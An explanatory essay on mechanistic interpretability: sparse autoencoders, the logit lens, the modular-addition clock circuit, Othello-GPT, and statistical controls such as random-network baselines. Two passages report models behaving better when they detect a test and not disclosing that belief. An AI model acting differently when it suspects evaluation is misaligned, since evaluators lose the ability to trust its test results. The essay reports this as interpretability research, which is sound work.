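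A commenter on Smith and colleagues' report suggested that an SAE might find the model's version of "harmful intent" and so score badly on a benchmark that uses people's version. The commenter compared this to a general whose foreign recruits have a slightly different idea of honour. Understanding the recruits' idea would help the general predict what they will do, even if it differs from the general's own. The commenter proposed testing whether SAE features predict what the model does next, such as whether it refuses. This would be a good experiment, although the linear probe did find a direction in the same activations that matched people's version almost perfectly.

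Nanda replied that the team had changed its mind because several attempts to use SAEs had failed and most of the successes seemed niche or contrived, not because of one experiment. If SAEs were a large advance, Nanda thought, good uses would be easier to find.

Other defenders of SAEs proposed narrower roles for them. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs only on medical text so that their limited number of features could cover one subject well. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs are especially good for discovering concepts researchers don't already know, and that the negative results mostly concern acting on known concepts.

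Google DeepMind's team largely agrees about discovery, crediting SAEs with showing, for instance, that language models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing. But even for discovery, SAEs need to be compared with simpler methods. Marks acknowledged that ordinary semantic search was a strong competitor in an exercise where investigators looked for what was wrong with a model.

### A partial retreat

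By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up trying to reverse engineer whole networks. It now starts with a problem relevant to safety, tries the simplest method and moves to a more complicated one only if that fails.

Its main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0 per cent of cases on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but partly because it could tell that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of work on them.

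In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao of OpenAI objected to the change of direction, arguing that fully understanding networks remains a reasonable goal and that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful circuits. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. This made the circuits for simple tasks much easier to understand. Google DeepMind's team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for the most capable models.

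Anthropic's team has since moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team historically aimed to break networks down into interpretable parts and understand them fully, but now focuses on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

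Neither company has abandoned SAEs. In its June *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic included a new variant and called SAEs a valuable tool. Its newer natural language autoencoders use one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used them to find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. Kantamneni had also co-led the critical study of SAEs. Like SAEs, natural language autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations, and their training does not directly reward true explanations.

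### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread in 2020. The word "mechanistic" distinguished the study of circuits, then a new approach in computer vision, from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier. Saliency methods were facing increasing criticism at the time.

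Studying the internals of models was less new in natural language processing (NLP), where academics had been doing it with language models since about 2016. Their workshop, BlackBoxNLP, began in 2018 and was immediately one of the most popular at any conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). When Olah's colleagues turned from images to language in 2021, they joined a field that already had its own methods and disputes.

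Saphra and Wiegreffe found people using "mechanistic interpretability" in four ways:

- research that explains a network's behaviour through causal mechanisms inside it;
- any research that describes a model's internals;
- any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community;
- any research on interpreting AI, especially language models.

The third meaning describes who did the research, not how they did it, which led to some odd classifications. In one guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not ROME, a 2022 method that uses patching to edit facts in a model. He wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct" because of its culture and research taste.

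Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, prefer the causal meaning and also apply it to earlier work in NLP and computer vision. This definition is the most useful for judging research because it depends on the kind of explanation rather than the researchers' social connections.

The community formed largely outside academic publishing. Until mid-2023, its members shared most of their research on blogs, forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Many joined from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, because they thought AI might threaten human survival. Some argued against publishing at all because they feared it would help companies build more dangerous systems.

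Many NLP researchers therefore did not know that this community existed, and its members may have taken the academics' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Popular tutorials and guides reinforced the separation because their reviews of language model research often began in 2021 or 2022. Their readers could easily conclude that the subject had started with Anthropic.

### Methods that newcomers rediscovered

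Activation patching is the clearest example of a method whose earlier history was overlooked. Nanda's guide credited it to the ROME paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its use in neural networks to two papers from 2020. The logit lens resembles probing, which NLP researchers had used since 2016 to extract linguistic information from activations. NLP researchers had also worked on sparse encodings since 2018, five years before Anthropic's SAE paper. A more distant precursor of steering is word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as vectors. It popularised looking for meaning in the sums and differences of those vectors.

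Newcomers who had not read the older papers were unaware of the pitfalls described in them. Around 2018, NLP researchers found that a badly designed probe could appear to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. They responded with better baselines and, later, causal tests. SAE researchers learned much the same lesson several years later.

The academics complained in public, mostly on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that "it's that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Others said particular results had already been published.

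Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the NLP side, and their evidence of complaints is largely such posts. These posts show that academics were annoyed, but not how often newcomers overlooked important work. Their examples of earlier methods are stronger evidence because readers can check the dates.

They also credit the newcomers in the mechanistic community with the field's new popularity, and say that the community's work on attention backs up its claims with causal tests more often than earlier work did. NLP researchers increasingly call their own work "mechanistic", partly because students and funders are looking for the term. They also mention the free pizza at student societies that discuss AI risk over meals.

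Nanda conceded that the mechanistic community had not engaged with specialist NLP venues. The ACL's former restrictions on preprints (drafts posted before review) had been one obstacle. The two groups have since mixed more. Saphra and Wiegreffe's timeline of the field includes the first mechanistic interpretability workshop at a major machine learning conference, in 2024. Established NLP researchers often speak at such meetings, but few mechanistic researchers attended NLP events.

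### How far the tools were responsible

Tools are only one explanation for the field's growth. The rise of language models is probably the most important, because GPT-3 and its successors drew researchers from many areas into studying text. Language was still a secondary subject in 2020, when Saphra found that papers at a leading machine learning conference were more than three times as likely to cite the main computer vision conference as any ACL conference. BlackBoxNLP's early popularity shows that people wanted to understand language models before TransformerLens or Neuronpedia existed.

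Funding and mentorship also mattered. Charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, gave millions in grants for mechanistic interpretability. MATS became a main route into the field for people from outside machine learning. It also helped produce the criticism of SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes research that Kantamneni and Engels did there under Nanda's mentorship.

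The history of SAEs suggests that a laboratory's prestige can matter more than a convenient tool. Anthropic's paper set off a wave of work within months, while seven papers on sparse encoding in NLP between 2018 and 2023 had no comparable effect. Two of the 11 follow-ups on Saphra and Wiegreffe's list were releases of open dictionaries, Gemma Scope and a set from EleutherAI, so interest in SAEs led to those dictionaries before they attracted more people to the work. But language models had also become far more capable and famous by 2023, which may explain part of the difference.

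Linear probes also give reason to doubt that convenience decides what people study. They are much simpler than SAEs and need much less compute, and researchers had used them for years. Even so, the Google DeepMind team had worked on SAEs for more than a year before it was surprised by how well linear probes performed. SAEs had been more appealing because researchers hoped they would give a complete list of a model's concepts, whereas a probe detects one concept at a time.

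Tools probably had more influence over what people worked on after joining the field than over whether they joined. The popularity of the indirect object identification circuit is hard to explain without notebooks that load the right model, supply the prompts and draw the graphs. But even here, the effect of tools is hard to separate from the effect of mentoring, because Nanda provided a large share of both.

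Counts of papers or citations would not settle whether the tools influenced what researchers chose to study. A citation of TransformerLens shows that someone used it, not that they would have chosen another topic without it. Some NLP researchers also adopted the label "mechanistic" for the kind of work they were already doing, so part of the apparent growth in papers with that label may be a change of name.

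### Questions without a convenient tool

Researchers studied some subjects less partly because the available software made them harder to investigate. The first attribution graphs did not show why attention heads attend where they do. Most notebooks load a finished model, which makes it hard to see how its neurons developed during training.

Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this second gap led the field to a wrong conclusion. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, which introduced the idea of superposition with the example of a car feature spread over neurons for dogs. He now thinks he and his co-authors misread that circuit, the only one of its kind he ever saw, because no later neuron uses the combination that was supposed to represent a car.

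When he watched neurons develop, he often found that apparently unrelated meanings had a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic.

### Did small and old models skew the conclusions?

Cammarata also blames the models that researchers chose. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with later improvements to its architecture, and found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this is right, early researchers mistook a fault in their favourite model for a general property of neural networks.

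He makes a similar argument about language models. The median neuron in the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata and colleagues estimate that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" (presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job and another 7 per cent have two related jobs.

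These figures come from different measures, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the model. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Allowing for meanings that grew out of each other is risky, because a determined observer can find a connection between almost any two ideas. The training history can help, as it did with "diy", if researchers use it to predict connections rather than to explain them afterwards.

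Firmer evidence that small models can mislead comes from the logit lens and transcoders, which both looked better on GPT-2 than on some other models. Other conclusions drawn from small models may also need checking on other models.

Small models also limit the questions that researchers can ask. Researchers can't use GPT-2 to study why a model behaves better when it detects signs of a test, because GPT-2 doesn't do this. Nor can they use it to study long chains of reasoning or agents that use tools, which are among the behaviours that Google DeepMind's team most wants to understand.

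A tiny model is still the right choice for some questions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) wanted to know which connections between features are useful and which are accidents of packing many features into a small space. They had suspected such accidental connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku but could not confirm them. With a one-layer transformer, they could measure how individual connections affected the output.

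GPT-2 is slowly giving way to larger models as the usual starting point, though researchers still use it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced an improved technique for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers, along with code and a Neuronpedia demo that runs on Qwen3.6-27B, a model about 200 times the size of GPT-2 small. A month later, *Tracing Feature Circuits* (nuppal, 2026) described building transcoders for every attention and MLP component of GPT-2, including the parts that determine where attention goes.

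## What newcomers using open tools found that held up

Anyone can download a small, old model and study its internals. Several of the field's best-known results came from people who did this without the backing of a large laboratory, and other researchers have since tested some of those results thoroughly. Few of the people behind the original results were complete beginners, though, and some needed only ordinary tools.

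### The logit lens

The logit lens is the best candidate for a discovery by an outsider. Nobody can be sure nostalgebraist was one, because nostalgebraist wrote under a pseudonym and did not mention any research training. The work needed GPT-2's weights, which OpenAI had released, and some code. Nostalgebraist shared the code in a Colab notebook so that readers could try other texts. A teaching chapter by the Bau Lab, a university research group, introduces this family of techniques with the "anonymous blog post".

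In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist's two main claims were that GPT-2 has a rough guess at the next token by its middle layers, which it then refines, and that it discards its input almost at once. After a single layer, the model's state already looked more like the final prediction than like the input token.

Readers soon corrected the second claim. Nostalgebraist had compared each layer with the final prediction using KL divergence, which for two probability distributions P and Q is

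D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

This isn't a true distance, so a large drop in it after the first layer doesn't show that the model has moved far from its input. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested measuring the divergence from the input instead. Measured that way, the jump away from the input was much smaller, and some rare words, such as "plasma", stayed fairly prominent in later layers. Nostalgebraist added the new graphs and called the earlier picture misleading.

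The post also described how the lens could fail. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer, which would keep all the information but make the output step produce nonsense. Belrose and colleagues found something like this in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They called it representational drift, meaning that a model may represent the same feature differently from one layer to the next. Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. If h is the residual stream at that layer, the two methods compute

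logit lens: scores = output step(h)

tuned lens: scores = output step(Ah + b)

where training sets A and b while the model's own weights stay fixed. Nostalgebraist had started in this direction in May 2021, with a second notebook that tried a modified output step on several models, including GPT-Neo. The change helped dramatically with some of them.

Using the improved method, Belrose and colleagues confirmed that predictions tend to converge smoothly and that each layer predicts the next token better than the one before. The first claim therefore held up, but the original method is unreliable on an unfamiliar model.

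### Addition on a clock face

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking, a puzzle that OpenAI researchers had reported. A small network trained on arithmetic can memorise its training examples, fail on all others for a long time, and then quite suddenly get those right too.

Nanda was an independent researcher when the paper came out, but had studied at Cambridge, held several research internships and worked with Olah at Anthropic, so was not a newcomer in the usual sense. The acknowledgements credit Anthropic's team with mentorship "without which this investigation would never have happened". Two of the other authors worked at Berkeley. Tom Lieberum, also independent, built a minimal version of the experiment and noticed surprising repeating patterns inside the network.

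The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and learned to solve the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Nanda spent a week and a half examining the weights before working out the network's method, and another week or two refining the explanation.

The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1.

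1. **Turn each number into an angle.** An hour is 30°, so 10 becomes A = 300° and 3 becomes B = 90°. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. **Add the angles.** Two identities from school trigonometry do this without measuring an angle:

   cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

   sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

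The point (0.87, 0.5) lies at 30°, which is one o'clock. The network doesn't have to subtract 12, because angles repeat after a full turn. It then scores each possible answer as cos(A + B − C), where C is that answer's angle. Here the score equals 0.87 cos C + 0.5 sin C, and the right answer, one o'clock, scores 1.

The wrong answers on either side, 12 and 2, score 0.87, which is close to the right answer's score. On a clock with 113 hours, they would score 0.998. To separate the right answer from its neighbors, the network uses several clocks whose hands move at different speeds and adds up the scores. Adding one clock whose hand moves 150° per hour is enough to show the effect.

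| Answer | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 12 or 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 11 or 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 or 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 or 5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 or 6 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The lead over the nearest rival grows from 0.13 to 1. The trained network used five clocks, whose hands turn 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times every 113 steps.

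Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse. Removing everything except the five cut its loss by 70 per cent, presumably because the rest was noise. If the account is right, only ten directions in the MLP should matter, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. When the researchers deleted those ten, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

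The account also explained the sudden improvement. The researchers measured the clocks' contribution throughout training and found that the method had been developing since about pass 1,400, while memorised answers still outweighed it. From about pass 9,400, the network lost the memorised answers, and accuracy on new pairs rose sharply.

### How the clock account changed

Other researchers have repeatedly found the circles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circles a robust regularity, citing seven studies of modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model, a type of network that generates images, to add numbers presented as pictures, and found periodic features and trigonometric identities in it.

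The second step, adding the angles, has been harder to settle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and reported that some used a different "pizza" method, which averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3, the midpoint is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15°, half of the correct 30°. All pairs that add to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer.

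The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock, because their midpoint is the centre whatever their sum. This is true of both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, for example. Zhong and colleagues therefore expected a pizza network's score for the right answer to shrink as the two numbers moved apart, in proportion to |cos((A − B)/2)|. In a network with fixed attention, a formula with this factor explained 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from one circle, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

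This seemed to show that small changes in design could lead networks to different algorithms, which would make it harder to apply lessons from one network to another. Two papers from a group based mainly at McGill University and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, have since disputed it. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that all these networks follow one general plan. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to candidates that lie close together on its own clock, and together the groups single out one. They compared this to the Chinese remainder theorem, under which, for example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

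For the second paper, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had posted on GitHub. If the "clock" network added the angles in its attention layer, every pair of numbers with the same sum should arrive at the same point on the rim of a circle. Instead, the inputs to its first layer of neurons filled a disc, as they did in the "pizza" network. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variation in both networks. The group concluded that the pure clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

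This 2025 case is a good example of open files leading to a correction, but not of newcomers making one. One author, Doina Precup, also works at Google DeepMind, and another is independent.

It leaves much of the 2023 account unchanged, including the circles, the handful of frequencies and the way the network scores answers. The ablations could not have revealed the problem, because they tested the neurons' output. A neuron that applies a nonlinear function to the sum of two waves can produce the products used in the identities, much as (x + y)² contains 2xy. The neurons' output can therefore look the same whether attention multiplied the waves or only added them.

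Researchers proposed early on that a version of the clock method would also explain networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). According to McCracken and colleagues, a later team examined such networks and found a different mechanism.

Work on multiplication went better. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, explains that multiplication had looked messy because earlier researchers had searched for the wrong kind of wave. The network it studied turns multiplication into addition of exponents. With a modulus of 7, for instance, 3² leaves a remainder of 2 and 3³ leaves a remainder of 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves a remainder of 5, the same as 2 × 6.

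### The board inside Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it, which flips the discs to the player's colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves without showing it a board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), they reported that they could still recover the state of the board from the model's activations, but that non-linear probes worked much better than linear ones.

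Nanda found this suspicious because it suggested that the model might not store features as directions, and much of the field's work depends on the assumption that models do. The reply, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, took about 20 hours of experiments over a weekend. Nanda noticed a neuron that responded to white on one square and black on another at odd moves, and to the opposite colours at even moves. The model plays both sides, so it represented each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by whether it was black.

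This explains why the linear probes had failed. Suppose one direction has the value +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs". A black disc then has the value +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. These values average to zero, so a linear probe trained on all moves cannot use this direction to detect black discs.

The post tested only a few cases. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) followed it with a fuller study, *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They reported that linear probes classified squares correctly about 75 per cent of the time when the labels were black, white and empty, and 99.6 per cent of the time when the labels were mine, yours and empty. They then added a direction to the residual stream to change the board represented in the model's activations in 1,000 test positions, and compared the model's predictions with the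 legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, slightly lower than with Li's more complicated method.

Experts did this work quickly, using open material. Nanda was already employed by the time of the post, which carries a disclaimer on his employer's behalf, and the third author, Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, had worked on the original study. They used TransformerLens for the interventions, and Nanda wrote that the project would have been impossible without the weights, data and code that Li had released.

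The main result has held up well. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports 99.5 per cent accuracy with the same labels. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, compared their internal representations without relying on probes, and found that the models had learned similar board layouts.

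In October 2026, *How High Is 0.6?* applied a harder test. Many discs never flip, so a probe can score well using only where each player has put discs. The study used a baseline given the board as it would be without any flips. The mine/theirs linear probe still closed 92 per cent of the gap between this baseline and the best possible score.

Other work has qualified this result. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that from about halfway through a game, the model often worked out its legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so it probably uses shortcuts as well. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested how Othello models generalised to small new tasks. The models made legal moves nearly 100 per cent of the time, but did not rely on the board in the new tasks. A model can therefore represent the board accurately and use it to choose moves without having a general understanding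 of the game.

The open material also gave less established people somewhere to start. *othello gpt 1* (2025) first replicates the earlier results on a smaller 6×6 board, then describes 16 hours spent over two days looking for new linear features and using them to interpret an attention head. It is too early to count those features as findings that held up, because they have not had the outside testing that the original board result has had.

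### Sparse autoencoders and glitch tokens

Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues published their paper on sparse autoencoders in September 2023, about three weeks before Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. They used Pythia models, which EleutherAI had released, and found that the autoencoders' features were easier to interpret than those from older methods. The group had experienced help from Lee Sharkey, a co-author who had described an early version of the method in late 2022 while working at the company Conjecture. Later researchers confirmed that the method finds many readable features, but disappointing results such as Google DeepMind's have lowered hopes for what people can do with them.

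Finding glitch tokens took even less equipment. In early 2023, Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins, who were on the MATS mentoring programme, noticed strange entries in the vocabulary that GPT-2 and related models share. One was "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they prompted one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models to repeat it, the model output "distribute". This was probably because the name was common in the text used to build the vocabulary but very rare in the model's training text, so the model never learned how to handle it. Researchers at Cohere later wrote automatic tests for such tokens and found them in many other models. The first clues came from open models' token vectors, but anyone could see the strange behaviour by typing into a web page.

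### Would these discoveries have happened anyway?

Most of these findings would probably have been made anyway, though perhaps later or less publicly. Sparse autoencoders are the clearest case, since Anthropic was about to publish its own results. But without Cunningham's paper, outsiders would have had to start from Anthropic's experiments on a private one-layer model instead of experiments on models they could download.

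Nanda and colleagues found the clock algorithm using PyTorch and other general-purpose Python libraries, without special interpretability software, in a network small enough for anyone to train. A mentor at Anthropic seems to have mattered more than any tool. Nanda told the podcast AXRP that a DeepMind researcher had come up with the same algorithm independently.

Somebody else could have trained another model like Othello-GPT, but it would have taken far longer than a weekend. The idea had also occurred to Olah, who predicted an underlying linear representation in a discussion with Wattenberg before learning of Nanda's result. Wattenberg expected a truly non-linear one.

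The discovery of the logit lens depended on luck as well as access to an open model. The method worked on GPT-2, the obvious open model to use in 2020, but on GPT-Neo-2.7B it produces nothing sensible before layer 21. A blogger who had started with GPT-Neo-2.7B might well have given up.

Openness more clearly helped researchers check each other's results. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could examine the same networks that Zhong and colleagues had described, so differences in training could not explain their disagreement. Nostalgebraist's notebook and Li's weights also let critics check the original work directly.

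### The attempts nobody counted

These cases show that people outside large laboratories can produce results that last. I can't estimate from them how often this happens, because I didn't choose them at random and they are famous largely because they succeeded.

 

Failed projects leave much less of a public record. Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that several mentored projects had started from an elegant hypothesis that turned out to be wrong. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda admitted to having been "pretty lucky" with that project and warned readers against generalising from one example. Nobody seems to have counted how many people opened the same notebooks and stopped after finding nothing, or found something false and never realised it.

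To get a fair sample, researchers could take every project begun in one year through a set of courses, hackathons and public problem lists, including abandoned ones. They would record each person's training, mentor and tools, and the main claim of each finished project. Other people would then retest these claims, along with claims from that year's laboratory papers, without knowing who had made them. Retesting only the claims that attracted attention would bring back the original bias.

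If 40 of 200 claims survived, the estimated success rate would be 20 per cent, give or take about 5.5 points. That would be precise enough to reveal a large difference between newcomers and laboratories. In *The Story is Not the Science*, experts needed an average of 2.2 hours to check an interpretability project. At that rate, checking 200 projects would take about 440 hours, not counting the time needed to design new tests.

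## False and inflated claims, and the checks that catch them

A new claim may take minutes to make but can take hours to retest. A notebook can patch all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small and show the results in one grid, and Neuronpedia lets visitors search 50 million features for a word. People tend to look at the strongest result, which may be strong by chance. Four habits turn such chance results into false claims: choosing the best of many plots, generalising from one prompt, mistaking a label for a mechanism, and using a weak baseline.

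### Searching until something matches

Suppose someone wants to find a feature for medical questions. They write ten prompts, five medical and five not, and check 1,000 features for one that is active on the medical prompts and silent on the rest. Suppose also that none of the features has anything to do with medicine, and that each is active on any given prompt with a probability of one half, like a coin toss. The chance that a particular feature matches all ten prompts is

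(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

With 1,000 features to choose from, the researcher should expect about one perfect match and has a 62 per cent chance of finding at least one. About eleven features will match on at least nine prompts. Both expected counts double if the researcher also accepts features that are silent on medical prompts and active on everything else.

Published SAEs, such as the 262,000-feature ones in Gemma Scope 2, are often much larger than this. The table shows how many perfect matches to expect by chance.

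| Prompts | 1,000 features | 262,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 256 |
| 15 | 0.03 | 8 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 0.00003 | 0.008 |

Testing the features on a second set of prompts exposes most of these accidental matches. Each of the eleven near-perfect features has only about a 1 per cent chance of matching nine or more of ten new prompts, so probably none will.

The exact numbers for real SAE features will differ from those for coin tosses, because SAE features are active on few prompts and many respond to related things. Related features also create a problem that more prompts of the same kind won't solve. If all the medical prompts are questions and all the others are statements, a feature for question marks will match the medical prompts every time, as Google DeepMind's team found with its data on harmful requests. The new prompts therefore need to vary in everything except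 the property under test.

Researchers can also widen the search without noticing. One who finds no feature for medicine may settle for one that seems to mean "asking for advice" or "worried tone". Someone who would accept any of 20 such properties, each sorting the ten prompts differently, has in effect made 20,000 comparisons and should expect about 20 perfect matches by chance. Trying several layers, steering strengths or wordings adds more comparisons, and a reader who sees only the final plot can't tell how many were made.

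Generalising from one prompt is a simpler mistake. If a patch changes the answer on one randomly chosen prompt, we can rule out only success rates below 5 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Ten successes out of ten raise that lower limit to 74 per cent, and 50 out of 50 raise it to 94 per cent. These figures are too optimistic in practice, because people seldom choose prompts at random. They tend to use the tutorial's prompt, or the first one that gave a clean answer.

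### The dead salmon

In a famous example from neuroscience, researchers in 2009 put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time reported places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted what was in the pictures. It was bound to find something, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

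*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a version of BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and averages the activations for each sentence. It then tests whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlate with the sentence being positive or negative. Several correlations pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

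A correction for multiple tests handles this easy case. The simplest one divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of 1,000 features needs a p-value below 0.00005. The correction helps less when a random network produces a large effect, which happens more often than one might expect. A random network still gives each word its own consistent vector, so averaging the vectors over a review preserves some information about which words it contains. A linear probe can learn from that information that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews.

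For such cases, the paper proposes running the whole analysis on many randomised copies of the network and comparing the scores. If B is the number of copies, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the real network) / (B + 1)

If 7 of 100 copies match or beat the real network, p is 8/101, or about 0.08. Twenty copies are enough to get p below 0.05 if none of them matches or beats the real network.

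The paper applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 randomised networks for each. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews much better than guessing, but no layer differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers differed significantly. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m. The randomised copies kept the trained token vectors, which explained about 45 per cent of the variation on their own. After the vectors passed through the random layers, this fell to about 38 per cent. The trained model's last layers did significantly better than that, so the model adds some geographical structure of its own.

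These results show how much the choice of baseline matters, because comparing the probe only with guessing credits the network with information that was already in the words. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, since the task may have been so easy that the words alone could nearly solve it. The trained network's advantage over the random ones also grew in the later layers. A review such as "I expected to hate it" would be a better test, because no single word reveals its sentiment.

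The paper also describes controls that need less compute. A researcher can shuffle the labels, randomise one block of the network or rotate the activations in a random direction, and several of these take no more than one run of the model. Each control tests something different. Randomising everything tests whether training matters at all, while randomising everything except the trained token vectors, as in the geography experiment, tests what the later layers contribute.

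### Saliency maps and sparse autoencoders on random networks

Interpretability researchers had used random networks as a control well before the salmon paper. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made the idea well known. For a simple model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, one saliency map is just the two weights, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input. Replacing the weights with different ones therefore has to change the map.

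Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the same was true of real classifiers. They randomised the weights all at once, one layer after another, or in only one layer, and compared the new maps with the originals. In a second test, they compared the maps with those from a model trained on shuffled labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM as two methods whose maps did not depend on the model's weights or training data. An edge detector could draw the outline of a bird without any trained network, yet that outline can seem like a good explanation for the answer "bird".

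*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of this control depends on the images. It used tasks in which each image contained several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one of them determined the label. Guided backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both passed on these images. If a photograph contains one object, a good map and a bad one may both highlight it, so a similar map from a random network doesn't prove much. A control works best on images where right and wrong explanations would look different.

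Seven years after the first saliency tests, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a copy with every weight replaced by random noise of the same average size and spread;
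- a similar copy that kept the trained token vectors;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control in which every occurrence of a token got fresh noise, so that the same word never had the same vector twice.

For each SAE, they sampled 100 features, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote a label for each one. The model was then given passages with certain tokens marked and had to judge from the label whether the marks were in the right places. Random guessing would score 0.5.

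On the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The SAEs' reconstruction measures were often similar too. On the smallest models, the randomised versions did noticeably worse than the trained ones, and an earlier Anthropic study had also found a clear gap in a one-layer model. The score was therefore least informative on the larger models, which researchers most want to understand.

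Heap and colleagues did find a difference in what the features responded to. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

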